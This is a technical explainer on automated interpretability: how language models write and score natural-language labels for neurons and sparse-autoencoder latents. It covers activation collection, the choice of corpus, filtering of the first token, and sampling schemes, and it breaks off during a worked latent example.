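# Generating natural-language explanations of neurons and features from top-activating examples

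## What is being labelled, and how the procedure runs

Automated interpretability uses one language model to describe, in ordinary words, what the internal parts of another language model respond to. One example from Neuronpedia, a public website that collects these short descriptions, is "superlatives like 'most' and 'more'". It labels one of 24,576 entries in a dictionary for a single layer of GPT-2 Small. People used to write the descriptions by hand, which is still feasible for a few dozen parts but not for the 50 million or so entries that visitors can now search on Neuronpedia.

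A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes a list of numbers, called the layer's activations. A neuron is one position in such a list, usually in the feed-forward (MLP) block, the part of a layer that works on each token separately. GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, has 48 layers with 6,400 MLP neurons each, or 307,200 in total. For labelling, a neuron is treated as a series of activations, one per token, so a text of 64 tokens gives 64 numbers. The neuron "fires" where its activation is high, and the label is a guess at what those places in the text have in common.

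The subject model is the language model under study. A second language model, the explainer, reads texts on which a neuron fires and writes a label for the neuron. A scorer then uses the label to predict where the neuron fires in other texts. The explainer and scorer are often the same model, run in separate conversations.

### Why neurons are hard to name

Many neurons have no short description. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Labels for these neurons tend to be vague. For example, Neuronpedia labels one neuron of GPT-2 Small "specific terms, measurements, and numeric values related to science, technology, and medicine", which is broad enough to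 fit much of the text in a textbook.

The usual explanation for this is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. For example, a layer with two neurons could represent three concepts if Korean text set the neurons to (1, 0), HTTP requests to (0, 1) and citations to (1, 1). Each neuron would then fire on two of the concepts. But a token with both Korean and an HTTP request would also give (1, 1), the same as a citation, so the arrangement only works if concepts rarely occur together.

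Superposition may not be the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues also trained models in a way that ruled it out and still found them. They explain this with an example in which a single neuron is either on or off, and there are four equally common kinds of text, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires on one kind only, the model predicts that kind perfectly and guesses among three tokens on the rest, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires on two kinds, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.7. Because training reduces the loss, it favours the neuron with two meanings.

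### Sparse autoencoders and their latents

If concepts correspond to combinations of neurons, the thing to label is the combination. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a large dictionary of such combinations from a layer's activations. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, the encoder turns the activation vector *x* of one token into a longer vector *f*:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e (x - b_d) + b_e)$$

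Here $W_e$ is a matrix of learned weights, $b_e$ and $b_d$ are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of *f* is the activation of one latent. (Many papers call latents "features", a word that also gets used for the concepts themselves.) The decoder then rebuilds the original vector:

$$\hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

Each column of $W_d$ is a direction in the layer's activation space, and the decoder adds up these directions in proportion to how strongly their latents fire. Training minimises the average over tokens of

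$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The left term penalises reconstruction error. The right term penalises latent activity, so nearly all latents stay at zero on any token. The coefficient λ sets the balance between the two terms.

In the toy layer above, three latents can separate the three kinds of text: ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). Korean text at (1, 0) gives latent activations of (1, 0, 0), an HTTP request gives (0, 1, 0) and a citation gives (0, 0, 1), so each latent has one meaning. Adding up the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), each multiplied by its latent's activation, returns the original activations.

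Real dictionaries are less clean, but their latents are still much easier to interpret than neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. One author then graded 162 neurons and latents for interpretability on a 14-point rubric, looking at several activation levels for each, without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant he could not form a hypothesis. This is limited evidence, since it comes from one grader and one small model, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to his taste.

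For labelling, a latent, like a neuron, is represented by its activation on each token of a text. Once the encoder has computed these activations, the procedure is the same for latents and neurons.

### The procedure in one pass

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the procedure with a real latent, which can serve as the running example.

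1. Run a corpus through the subject model. Paulo and colleagues use 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a public text collection, in windows of 256 tokens.
2. Record the unit's activation on every token. For SAEs this is mostly a record of zeros: in their dictionaries fewer than 60 latents fire on a typical token.
3. Choose contexts, short windows of text around places where the unit fires. For the example latent these include "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back".
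4. Write the contexts into a prompt, with some indication of which tokens the unit fires on and how strongly.
5. Receive a sentence from the explainer. Here it begins "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change, often indicating a return".
6. Test the sentence. A scorer gets the label together with a shuffled mix of contexts, some activating and some not (one silent context concerns frozen pizzas), and sorts them.

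These steps don't examine how the unit affects the subject model's output. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter or be part of a sentence counter, and the activating contexts would look the same either way. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Google's Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation. It has no simple description in terms of the preceding text, and an ordinary label distinguishes its activating contexts from others only 60% of the time.

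### Where the method comes from

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced the procedure on 9 May 2023 in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, using GPT-4 to label every MLP neuron in GPT-2 XL. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the set-up. The OpenAI team ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from the training data through GPT-2 XL. For each neuron, they took the five excerpts with the highest activation on any single token and showed them to GPT-4 with the activation values written beside the tokens. GPT-4 then also did the scoring, predicting activations from its own labels.

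OpenAI reported that the results were mostly poor. Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in three hundred, received labels that scored 0.8 or better, and most of those neurons were uninteresting. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) reports that the team also searched one layer for directions that GPT-4 could explain, and that these reached an average score of 0.718, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The search selected directions using that same score, so the comparison favours them, but the result, like superposition, is a reason to look beyond single neurons.

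OpenAI released the labels and the activation records, and other groups built on them. The records are slightly inaccurate because the team ran its GPT-2 models with a slightly different activation function from the original, according to the repository notes mirrored by Ecosyste.ms. For GPT-2 Small, the recorded values are off by 0.009 at the median and 0.17 at the 99.9th percentile.

In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to latents, using Claude 2 as the explainer and 49 examples per unit instead of five. Paulo and colleagues then turned it into an open-source pipeline, a library called delphi, and used open-weight models to label SAEs for Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Their paper, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2025, contains most of the controlled comparisons of different ways to write labels.

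### What the scores measure

A label can be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI, the research group behind delphi, gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" covers every context where the latent fires (high recall) but also many where it doesn't (low precision). The label "stop after don't" has high precision but lower recall, because it leaves out "stop" after "won't". Common scores weight these two failures differently.

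Detection tests the label as a classifier of whole contexts. The scorer reads the label and five shuffled contexts at a time, and returns a one or a zero for each context. The score is the share of contexts it classifies correctly, and chance is 0.5. On 100 activating and 100 silent contexts, a score of 0.74 means 148 correct answers. The scorer might have recognised 60 of the activating contexts and rejected 88 of the silent ones, or recognised 88 and rejected 60.

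Detection is harder on real text than on that balanced mix because activating contexts are much rarer. Suppose the unit fires in one context out of a thousand, and a scorer using the label correctly classifies 60% of activating contexts and 88% of the others. Among 100,000 ordinary contexts, the scorer would find 60 of the 100 activating ones and raise nearly 12,000 false alarms. A label with a detection score of 0.74 carries information about the unit but can still be unusable as a search query.

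In fuzzing, the scorer sees each context with some tokens marked and judges whether the unit fires on those tokens. Chance is again 0.5. A label can do well on fuzzing but fail at detection. Paulo and colleagues found a latent whose label, about verbs that link a subject to further information, scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The scorer could confirm that a marked "is" fitted the label, but nearly every English sentence contains such a verb, so the label didn't help it pick out the sentences where the latent fires.

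Embedding similarity does not need a large scorer. A model with 400 million parameters converts the label and every context into vectors, and the score is the probability that a random activating context is closer to the label than a random non-activating one. Chance is again 0.5. Of the four methods, this one uses the least compute and is the roughest.

Simulation is the original scoring method, introduced by Bills and colleagues. The scorer predicts an activation for every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and true values, so chance is 0 and a perfect label would reach 1. The test contexts are traditionally a mix of random ones and those that activate the unit most strongly. Simulation is the most demanding of these tests. A label about web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation, because the simulator had to predict which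 part of each address activated the latent.

Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 labels fitted 700 contexts, to find out which score comes closest to human opinion. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation, 0.59 for detection and 0.32 for embedding similarity. Fuzzing and detection scores also correlate fairly well with each other (0.73 across 800 labels), and Paulo and colleagues recommend using both.

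All four tests are observational. They check whether a label predicts where a unit fires, so a label can pass without correctly describing what happens when someone switches the unit on or off. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tests causal claims separately. Paulo and colleagues built an intervention score for the same purpose, and found that latents with poor fuzzing scores tended to have somewhat more explainable effects on the output.

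### The Paulo test bed and its floor

Paulo and colleagues compared ways of writing labels by changing one part of a fixed setup at a time. They used a little over 500 latents from an SAE with 131,000 latents, trained on the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B (the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to). Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, compressed to 4 bits per weight, acts as both explainer and scorer. By default, the explainer receives 40 activating contexts of 32 tokens each. The scorer then tests each label on 100 activating contexts and 100 non-activating ones. The activating contexts come in equal parts from the ten deciles of the latent's activation range, so a label that fits only the strongest activations scores lower on the weak ones.

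The table gives median scores from Paulo and colleagues for Gemma 2 9B, with the interquartile range in brackets where it matters. The simulation figures are based on only 100 latents.

| What is scored | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random explanation | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.02 |
| Latents of a randomly initialised SAE | 0.55 | 0.54 | – | – |
| Neurons, 32 most active per token | 0.62 | 0.59 | – | – |
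| Latents of the trained SAE | 0.76 (0.67–0.86) | 0.74 (0.63–0.85) | 0.67 (0.57–0.80) | 0.29 (0.28–0.32) |

The random explanation scores at chance, as expected. The randomly initialised SAE is a stricter baseline. Its latents point in arbitrary directions, but it keeps only the 50 or so largest activations on each token so that they fire about as rarely as trained latents. The explainer's labels for them still score slightly above chance, presumably because even an arbitrary direction correlates with something in the text.

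The median trained latent scores about 0.2 above that floor on both fuzzing and detection. A change of method that adds 0.02 is therefore larger than it sounds, because it covers a tenth of that distance. But scores vary far more between latents than between methods. With some 500 latents and the spread in the table, a back-of-envelope estimate puts the uncertainty in a median at roughly 0.01, so a difference of 0.01 between two settings is weak evidence that either is better.

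A baseline is more important for judging neuron scores than latent scores. In Llama 3.1 8B, explanations of the 32 most active neurons per token score 0.55 on fuzzing and 0.53 on detection, no better than explanations of random directions in Gemma. Explanations of latents from the Llama model's residual stream score 0.81 on fuzzing and 0.83 on detection.

A high score can also come from the corpus rather than from anything the subject model has learned. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their small model, trained an SAE on the shuffled model, and found that its latents had a higher median automated score than the intact model's. Many of the shuffled model's latents fired on every occurrence of one particular token, and a label for that is easy to write and confirm. Among latents not tied to a single token, the intact model's scored higher.

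## Collecting activations from a corpus

Labelling starts with a record of where each unit fires in a large body of text. The label and its score both come from this record, so the choice of text limits what a label can cover. A latent that responds to Korean poetry will look dead if the text contains no Korean poetry.

### Running the text through the model

A tokenizer turns the documents into tokens, and the collection program cuts these into windows of equal length. The subject model processes each window separately, so text before the window does not affect the activations. The program saves each latent activation above zero at every layer under study.

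Paulo and colleagues split their 10 million tokens into about 39,000 windows of 256 tokens each. In the delphi documentation, EleutherAI recommends using at least 10 million tokens.

Window length matters because a latent can only respond to text inside the window. In a 256-token window, the average token has about 128 others before it, and in a 1,024-token window it has about 512. The Gemma 2 SAEs that Paulo and colleagues labelled were trained on windows of 1,024 tokens. A latent in these SAEs that depends on something several paragraphs back may never fire in a short window.

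### Discarding the first token

Many tokenizers put a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token in front of every text. Nothing comes before this token, so its activation vector is the same in every window. A latent that fires on it would gain 39,000 identical entries in the record, with no preceding text for the explainer to describe. For a rare latent, these entries would far outnumber those from real text.

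Activations on the first token are also often very large. Attention heads tend to put spare attention on it, and the early layers give it very large values in a few dimensions. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured how much of the variance in a middle layer's activations lies along a single direction, with and without such tokens. The table gives their percentages for texts of up to 128 tokens.

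| Model | All tokens | Without the first position | Without special tokens either |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.6 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no BOS added | 98.2 | 91.3 | 91.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 76.5 | 66.7 | 14.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 95.7 | 91.6 | 91.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 |

For Llama, dropping the first position only works if the text starts with a BOS token, so it is safer to add one and discard its activations. For Gemma, the filter has to check for the BOS token itself, not just position zero. In Pythia and Qwen, the huge values also occur at other positions, so a filter on vector norm works better. In Qwen3 8B, Delisle and Tan removed every activation vector whose norm was more than five times the median. This removed 0.8% of tokens, or about one per 128-token window, and reduced the dominant direction's share at one layer from 99.7%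 to 2.9%.

Keeping the first tokens can spoil labels. Delisle and Tan trained an SAE on GPT-2 with these tokens included, then labelled the 100 latents whose removal most harmed GPT-2's predictions. With a Qwen model writing the labels and a Mistral model testing them, these labels scored 0.47, where chance is 0.5, while labels for randomly chosen latents scored 0.75. When the two models swapped roles, the scores were 0.67 for the 100 latents and 0.71 for the random ones, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the explainer and scorer.

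Many published SAEs were never trained on BOS tokens. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) describe Google DeepMind's SAEs for Gemma 2, including those in the Paulo experiments. They trained these SAEs on every token except BOS, end-of-sequence tokens and padding (filler that brings short texts up to length). Such an SAE's output on a BOS token is more or less arbitrary, so Paulo and colleagues discard it.

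### What to store

Each firing is stored as three numbers: the token's position in the corpus, the latent's index in the dictionary, and the activation value. With 50 active latents per token, 10 million tokens produce 500 million triples for one layer, or 6 GB at four bytes per number. Storing window, position and latent as separate eight-byte integers would raise the total to 14 GB. The tokens add only 40 MB.

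In the 131,000-latent dictionaries that Paulo and colleagues used, an average of 30 to 66 latents are active per token, depending on the layer, so storing one layer's activations takes 3.6 to 8 GB. Storing them for all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B takes about 220 GB.

Storing only the non-zero values makes this practical. A full table of 131,000 latents by 10 million tokens would take about 5 TB per layer. Even the subject model's own activations, which have far fewer dimensions, take more space than the triples. Lieberum and colleagues needed about 100 TiB to store activations for 8 billion tokens at one site in Gemma 2 9B, or nearly 140 GB per 10 million tokens.

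Delphi splits its activation files by latent, so a program labelling one block of latents can load only the activations for that block.

Unlike latents, most neurons are at least slightly active on most tokens, so a full record for the 6,400 neurons in one layer of GPT-2 XL would take 256 GB. The program can instead keep a running list of each neuron's 20 strongest activations, replacing the weakest whenever it finds a stronger one. This also works for latents, and the lists for 131,000 of them need only about 20 MB.

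However, a running list keeps only the strongest activations. The average latent in the example above fires 3,800 times in 10 million tokens, so its top 20 are about the strongest half a percent. The list therefore contains no weaker examples to show the explainer or to test a label on.

A random sample of all firings solves this and takes little storage. To keep a sample of 100, the program saves the first 100 firings, then replaces a random saved one with the *n*th firing with probability 100/*n*. Every firing then has the same chance of ending up in the sample. If there is room for the full set of triples, storing it is better because the examples can be selected later.

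### How much text is enough

The expected number of firings is the latent's firing density multiplied by the number of tokens.

| Fires on one token in | Firings in 10 million tokens | Tokens needed for 200 firings |
|---|---|---|
| 2,600 (the average latent above) | 3,800 | 520,000 |
| 50,000 | 200 | 10 million |
| 1 million | 10 | 200 million |
| 10 million | 1 | 2 billion |

Two hundred firings is a reasonable minimum for the Paulo setup, which uses 40 activating contexts for explaining and 100 for scoring. A context often contains several firings. For example, a latent for idioms that fires on all three tokens of "over the moon" would get fewer than 70 contexts from 200 firings.

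For a latent that fires on one token in a million, 10 million tokens give about ten activations, which is enough to guess a label but not to test it. Storing activations for every latent over 200 million tokens would take 120 GB per layer, mostly for common latents that already have plenty of examples. A second pass can avoid this by storing activations only for latents that still have too few examples.

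A latent that doesn't fire in the corpus isn't necessarily dead, because it may fire on other text. If a latent fires on one token in 10 million, independently each time, it has a 37% chance ($e^{-1}$) of not firing in a sample of 10 million tokens. Real firings cluster, which makes that chance higher. For example, a latent for one video game might fire fifty times in a single article and nowhere else in the corpus.

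Paulo and colleagues counted how many latents in Gemma 2 9B fired too rarely to label from 10 million tokens. The figures are averages over layers, and the first percentage column includes the latents that never fire.

| Dictionary | Corpus | Window | Fire fewer than 200 times | Never fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,000 latents | RedPajama-v2 | 256 | 30% | 15% |
| 131,000 latents | RedPajama-v2 | 1,024 | – | 5% |
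| 131,000 latents | The Pile | 256 | 15% | 1% |
| 16,000 latents | RedPajama-v2 | 256 | about 10% | – |

In the first row, about 20,000 latents per layer never fire. Most of them can fire, since all but about 1,300 do when the same window and the same amount of text are used with the Pile, a public collection of many smaller datasets. Paulo and colleagues used a version of the Pile without copyrighted material and describe it as closer to the SAEs' training data. Longer windows also reduced the number of latents that never fire, but not by as much.

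Both changes make the text more like the SAE's training data, so the sensible default is to collect activations on the SAE's training corpus, with the same window length used in training. If that corpus isn't public, a reasonable alternative is to try several substitutes and count the latents that never activate on each.

The smaller dictionary has fewer rare latents, partly because the same number of active latents is spread over fewer entries. Paulo and colleagues suggest that the larger SAE also learned more latents specific to its dataset. If so, the choice of corpus matters more as dictionaries grow.

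### When the corpus misleads

For latents that do fire, the choice of corpus hardly affects the scores. Paulo and colleagues report a median detection score of 0.74 on RedPajama-v2 and 0.76 on the Pile, and embedding scores of 0.67 and 0.69, respectively. They conclude that active latents are about equally interpretable on either corpus.

The pipeline draws the contexts for explaining and testing from the same corpus, so its scores don't show whether a label holds on another corpus. A label that is only true of RedPajama would still score well there.

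In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that the same neuron's top examples can suggest different labels on different datasets. They took one vector per sentence from the last layer of BERT, an older Google language model, and treated each of its 768 entries as a neuron. They then looked up the ten sentences with the highest values for each neuron in each of four datasets. For neuron 221, the top examples from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia passages, they were sentences that began with a date and described historical events. In sentences from novels, they showed people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

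Each of these lists of top-activating examples would support a confident label. Across the four datasets, Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of the 25 lists for neurons, but also in 27 of the 33 lists for random directions. Both found one in 4 of the 29 random sets of sentences.

They traced the effect partly to the geometry of BERT's vector space. Each dataset occupies its own region, and similar sentences lie close together within it. In each region, some cluster lies furthest along any given direction, and its sentences fill the top ten. They share a topic because they are neighbours, whether or not the direction has anything to do with that topic. The annotators also contributed, since some were much readier than others to see a pattern.

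A further test checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation. It did for 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs within a single dataset, but for only 1.9% in all four datasets. So BERT has directions with a consistent meaning across corpora, but a pattern found in one corpus is weak evidence of such a direction.

SAE latents are probably less prone to this. BERT's neurons have some value on every sentence, so any dataset yields ten top-activating sentences for every neuron, whereas a latent unrelated to a dataset should mostly stay at zero on it. This conclusion comes from reasoning rather than measurement. A latent with several uses can also still show only one of them in a narrow corpus.

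A mixed corpus helps. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues this for the Pile, since each of its sets of top examples came from at least two of the Pile's component datasets, but acknowledges that a neuron's strongest examples could all come from one. The BERT results suggest that this is a real risk. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared a neuron's top-ten activations between pairs of datasets, the ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the rest, all ten activations from one dataset were stronger than any from the other, so a pooled top ten would have excluded the second dataset.

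Storing the source of each context alongside its activations lets the labeller check whether all the examples come from one place, or lets it draw some from each source. A stricter check is to write the label from one corpus and score it on another. If the score falls sharply, the label describes the corpus as much as the latent.

### Text for chat models

Web text is a poor match for a model fine-tuned for chat. It contains few system prompts, refusals or long exchanges between a user and an assistant, and almost none of the special tokens that mark whose turn it is. A latent that fires when the model is about to decline a request could look dead on 10 million tokens of web pages.

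There is some evidence that SAEs transfer from a base model to its chat version, but it comes from web text. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports how much next-token prediction loss rose when a layer's activations were replaced with reconstructions from SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 2B. Over 409,000 tokens of OpenWebText, the loss rose by 0.863 for the base model and 0.886 for the chat model. The similar increases suggest that the SAEs still fit the chat model when it processes web pages, but they are little evidence of how well the SAEs fit it in conversation.

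Lieberum and colleagues trained separate SAEs for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, at three layers. For SAEs like these, the corpus should include conversations in the format the model uses in practice. Tokenizers usually class turn markers as special tokens, so a filter that discards every special token would also discard the positions where some of the most chat-specific latents are likely to fire. Removing only BOS, end-of-sequence and padding tokens avoids this.

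### Units that need no explainer

Some units follow rules simple enough to detect by counting. EleutherAI tried two counting-based filters on GPT-2 SAEs, meant to run before any latents go to an explainer.

One looks for latents that fire at particular positions in the window, whatever the text. It records how often each latent fires at each position and computes the mutual information between firing and position, which measures how much the position reveals about whether the latent is active. If $p_t$ is the share of windows in which the latent fires at position *t*, and $\bar p$ is the average over all *T* positions, then

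$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[p_t \ln\frac{p_t}{\bar p} + (1-p_t)\ln\frac{1-p_t}{1-\bar p}\right]$$

$I$ is 0 for a latent that ignores position and about 0.33 for one that always fires on the first 100 of 1,000 positions and never after. Using a threshold of 0.05 from earlier work on neurons, EleutherAI found that positional latents were more common in early layers but made up less than 0.1% of the latents in any layer.

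That share may be too low, because the threshold doesn't suit sparse units. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the unit's firing, which is small for a unit that rarely fires. A latent that always fires at position 500 of 1,000, and nowhere else, depends entirely on position but has $I \approx 0.008$. To reach the 0.05 threshold, a unit must fire on roughly 0.5% to 1% of tokens, depending on the base of the logarithm. If 50 latents in a dictionary of 131,000 are active at a time, the average latent fires on only 0.04% of tokens. Dividing $I$ by the entropy of firing would put rare and common units on the same scale.

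The other filter is for latents that respond to particular tokens regardless of context. EleutherAI selects latents with 20 or fewer distinct tokens among the top 80% of their activations. To test each latent, it builds two sequences for each of these tokens, mixing the token with 19 random ones, which gives up to 40 sequences per latent. If the latent still fires on, say, 90% of them, its activation doesn't depend on context, and the list of tokens can serve as its label.

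EleutherAI ran the single-token filter on random samples of 1,000 latents from the odd-numbered layers of GPT-2, and a substantial portion of those in early layers matched. A similar search for latents that fire after particular tokens found only a handful. The single-token filter reduces calls to the explainer and makes average scores easier to interpret, since single-token latents are easy to explain and inflated the scores of Bricken and colleagues' shuffled model.

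### Keeping test text separate

A label should be tested on contexts that were not used to produce it. Delphi divides each latent's contexts into one set for explaining and another for testing, but two windows from the same document can still be in different sets. If a latent fires on football clubs in general, but most of its contexts come from one long article about Everton, the label "mentions of Everton" would pass a test on other parts of that article.

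Splitting by document prevents this. Delisle and Tan wrote their labels from one set of Wikipedia articles and tested them on another, with about 500,000 tokens in each. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) likewise uses separate ranges of documents from the Pile to train and evaluate SAEs. On web text, removing duplicates before the split also helps, because the same press release or licence text can appear on hundreds of sites.

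The amount of text needed for explaining and for scoring depends on the dictionary. Delisle and Tan's SAE for Pythia 1.4B has 8,192 latents, with 64 active per token, so the average latent fires about 3,900 times in 500,000 tokens. With 131,000 latents and 50 active per token, the average would be about 190, and most rare latents would have almost no activating examples in either set. The two sets also don't need to be the same size. If explaining uses 40 contexts per latent and scoring uses 100 activating ones, putting about 70% of the text in the scoring set makes the best use of the corpus for rare latents.

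## Choosing which activating contexts to show

An average latent fires thousands of times in 10 million tokens, but a typical prompt has room for only about 40 contexts. The 40 strongest often share an obvious theme that many of the others lack, while 40 chosen at random can be so varied that the explainer finds no theme.

### Ways to sample

A context's activation, for this purpose, is the highest activation on any of its tokens. For a unit with *N* activating contexts and a prompt that holds *k* of them, the usual schemes are:

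- Top *k*: take the *k* contexts with the highest activations.
- Random: draw *k* contexts from all *N*, each with the same chance.
- Quantile, or equal-count bands: rank the contexts by activation, cut the ranking into *B* bands of *N/B* contexts, and draw *k/B* from every band.
- Equal-width bands: divide the range from zero to the unit's maximum into *B* intervals of the same width, and draw *k/B* contexts from every interval.
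- Mixtures: combine two of these, for example ten top contexts and twenty from across the quantiles.

Equal-count and equal-width bands produce very different prompts because most activations are weak. For an invented latent with 1,000 activating contexts and a maximum activation of 10, the table gives the average number of contexts from each part of the activation range in a ten-context prompt. The two banded schemes each use five bands.

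| Activation | Contexts available | Top 10 | Random | Equal-count | Equal-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 800 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| 2–4 | 150 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 4–6 | 35 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 2 |
| 6–8 | 12 | 7 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 2 |
| 8–10 | 3 | 3 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 2 |

Because 80% of the contexts have activations below 2, four of the five equal-count bands lie entirely below 2. If the latent's meaning is only obvious in the 15 contexts with activations above 6, about six in seven equal-count prompts would contain none of those contexts, while every equal-width prompt would contain four.

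Random and equal-count sampling draw the same number of contexts from each part of the ranking on average, and the bands only remove the random variation around that average. The chance that no context comes from the top tenth of the ranking is 35% with ten random contexts and 1.5% with 40. The two schemes should therefore give similar labels when prompts contain many contexts, and banding should matter more when they contain few.

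Equal-width bands are sensitive to outliers because the maximum activation sets their width. If one context reached 50, each band would be 10 wide and the other 999 contexts would all fall into the lowest. Setting the top of the range at a high percentile instead of the maximum avoids this.

For neurons, random and equal-count sampling make less sense. Bricken and colleagues found that, on random text, an average neuron had zero activation on only 54% of tokens, compared with 88% for an average latent. A neuron that is active on nearly half of all tokens will be active somewhere in almost any 32-token context, so a random sample of its activating contexts is close to a random sample of the corpus. A neuron's prompt therefore needs to favour high activations, using either top *k* or equal-width bands.

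### Recipes in use

Bricken and colleagues were wary of the top-five recipe that Bills and colleagues used because, in their experience, many neurons with several meanings seem to have only one when people look at the top examples alone. Their recipe for latents has 49 examples:

- ten from the top activation interval;
- two from each of 12 other intervals, or 24 in all;
- five completely random ones;
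- ten in which the latent's top tokens appear in different contexts.

Bricken and colleagues show the explainer 49 examples. Of these, 34 come from across the activation range, with extra weight on the top, and the other 15 are for contrast. They divide the range into intervals evenly spaced by activation value and tell the explainer which interval each example came from. This is equal-width sampling, although later work often describes it as sampling from quantiles. Paulo and colleagues say their prompts follow Bricken and colleagues, but they sample from deciles, which each hold an equal number of examples, so their explainer sees far more weak activations.

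EleutherAI compared several schemes on latents from GPT-2 and Llama models in 2024:

- the top 10, 20 or 40 contexts;
- 20 or 40 drawn from the top 200;
- 10, 20 or 40 drawn from all activating contexts;
- a mixture of 20 from the top 200 and 20 from all of them.

For GPT-2, labels written from the top contexts alone scored worse than labels written from the whole distribution.

Delisle and Tan also used a mixture of up to ten top contexts and five from each quartile of the non-zero activations. For the invented latent above, this would give 30 contexts, with about ten above 6 and 16 below 2, but on average fewer than one between 4 and 6. Mixing top and quantile sampling covers both ends of the range but can leave few or no examples in the middle, where an equal-width scheme would place a fifth of its examples.

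### Measured effects

Paulo and colleagues compared three of the schemes on their standard test bed. The table gives median scores, with interquartile ranges in brackets.

| Score | Random contexts | Quantile contexts | Top contexts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.76 (0.68–0.86) | 0.77 (0.69–0.87) | 0.73 (0.64–0.83) |
| Detection | 0.74 (0.62–0.84) | 0.74 (0.64–0.85) | 0.72 (0.62–0.82) |
| Embedding | 0.66 (0.56–0.78) | 0.68 (0.57–0.80) | 0.70 (0.58–0.80) |

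Random and quantile sampling score almost the same, as expected for long prompts. Top-only sampling scores 0.04 lower on fuzzing and 0.02 lower on detection. The fuzzing gap is well above the rough uncertainty of 0.01 in a median. It is about a fifth of the difference between trained latents and those of a randomly initialised SAE, but also only about a fifth of the interquartile range.

The gap is still large enough to distort a comparison between dictionaries. On the same test bed, latents from a 131,000-latent dictionary scored 0.76 on fuzzing, and those from a 16,000-latent dictionary scored 0.73. If one team labelled the larger dictionary from top contexts and another labelled the smaller one from quantiles, this 0.03 difference could disappear.

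Top-only labels instead have the highest embedding score, at 0.70. One plausible reason is that top contexts produce short labels about one topic, which an embedding model places close to texts on that topic. A label with several clauses about grammar is not obviously close to any particular texts. This result deserves less weight than the other two because, of the scores in the table, embedding similarity agreed least well with human ratings. The differences are also small. Paulo and colleagues' default setting has a median embedding score of 0.67 in some of their comparisons and 0.68 in others.

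Paulo and colleagues also broke the scores down by activation decile, which shows a more consistent pattern than the medians. Labels from top contexts were more accurate on non-activating contexts but less accurate on activating ones, especially in the low deciles. Labels from the whole distribution were also less accurate on weak activations, but the drop was smaller. Sampling only top contexts tends to make labels too narrow, while sampling the whole distribution tends to make them too broad.

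### The buffer latent and the food latent

Paulo and colleagues give an example of each failure, one from a latent in layer 8 of Gemma 2 9B and the other from a latent in layer 32.

The layer 8 latent fires most strongly on text about buffers. When shown the top contexts, the explainer wrote a label about "the concept of a buffer", something that separates or protects, in the settings of physical barriers, chemical reactions and data processing. When shown a sample of the whole distribution, it wrote a label about separation in space or time (buffers, zones and cushions) that also covered "buff", "buffs" and Buffy, the television character. The broader label scored higher, with 0.95 on fuzzing and 0.93 on detection, compared with 0.80 and 0.74 for the narrower one.

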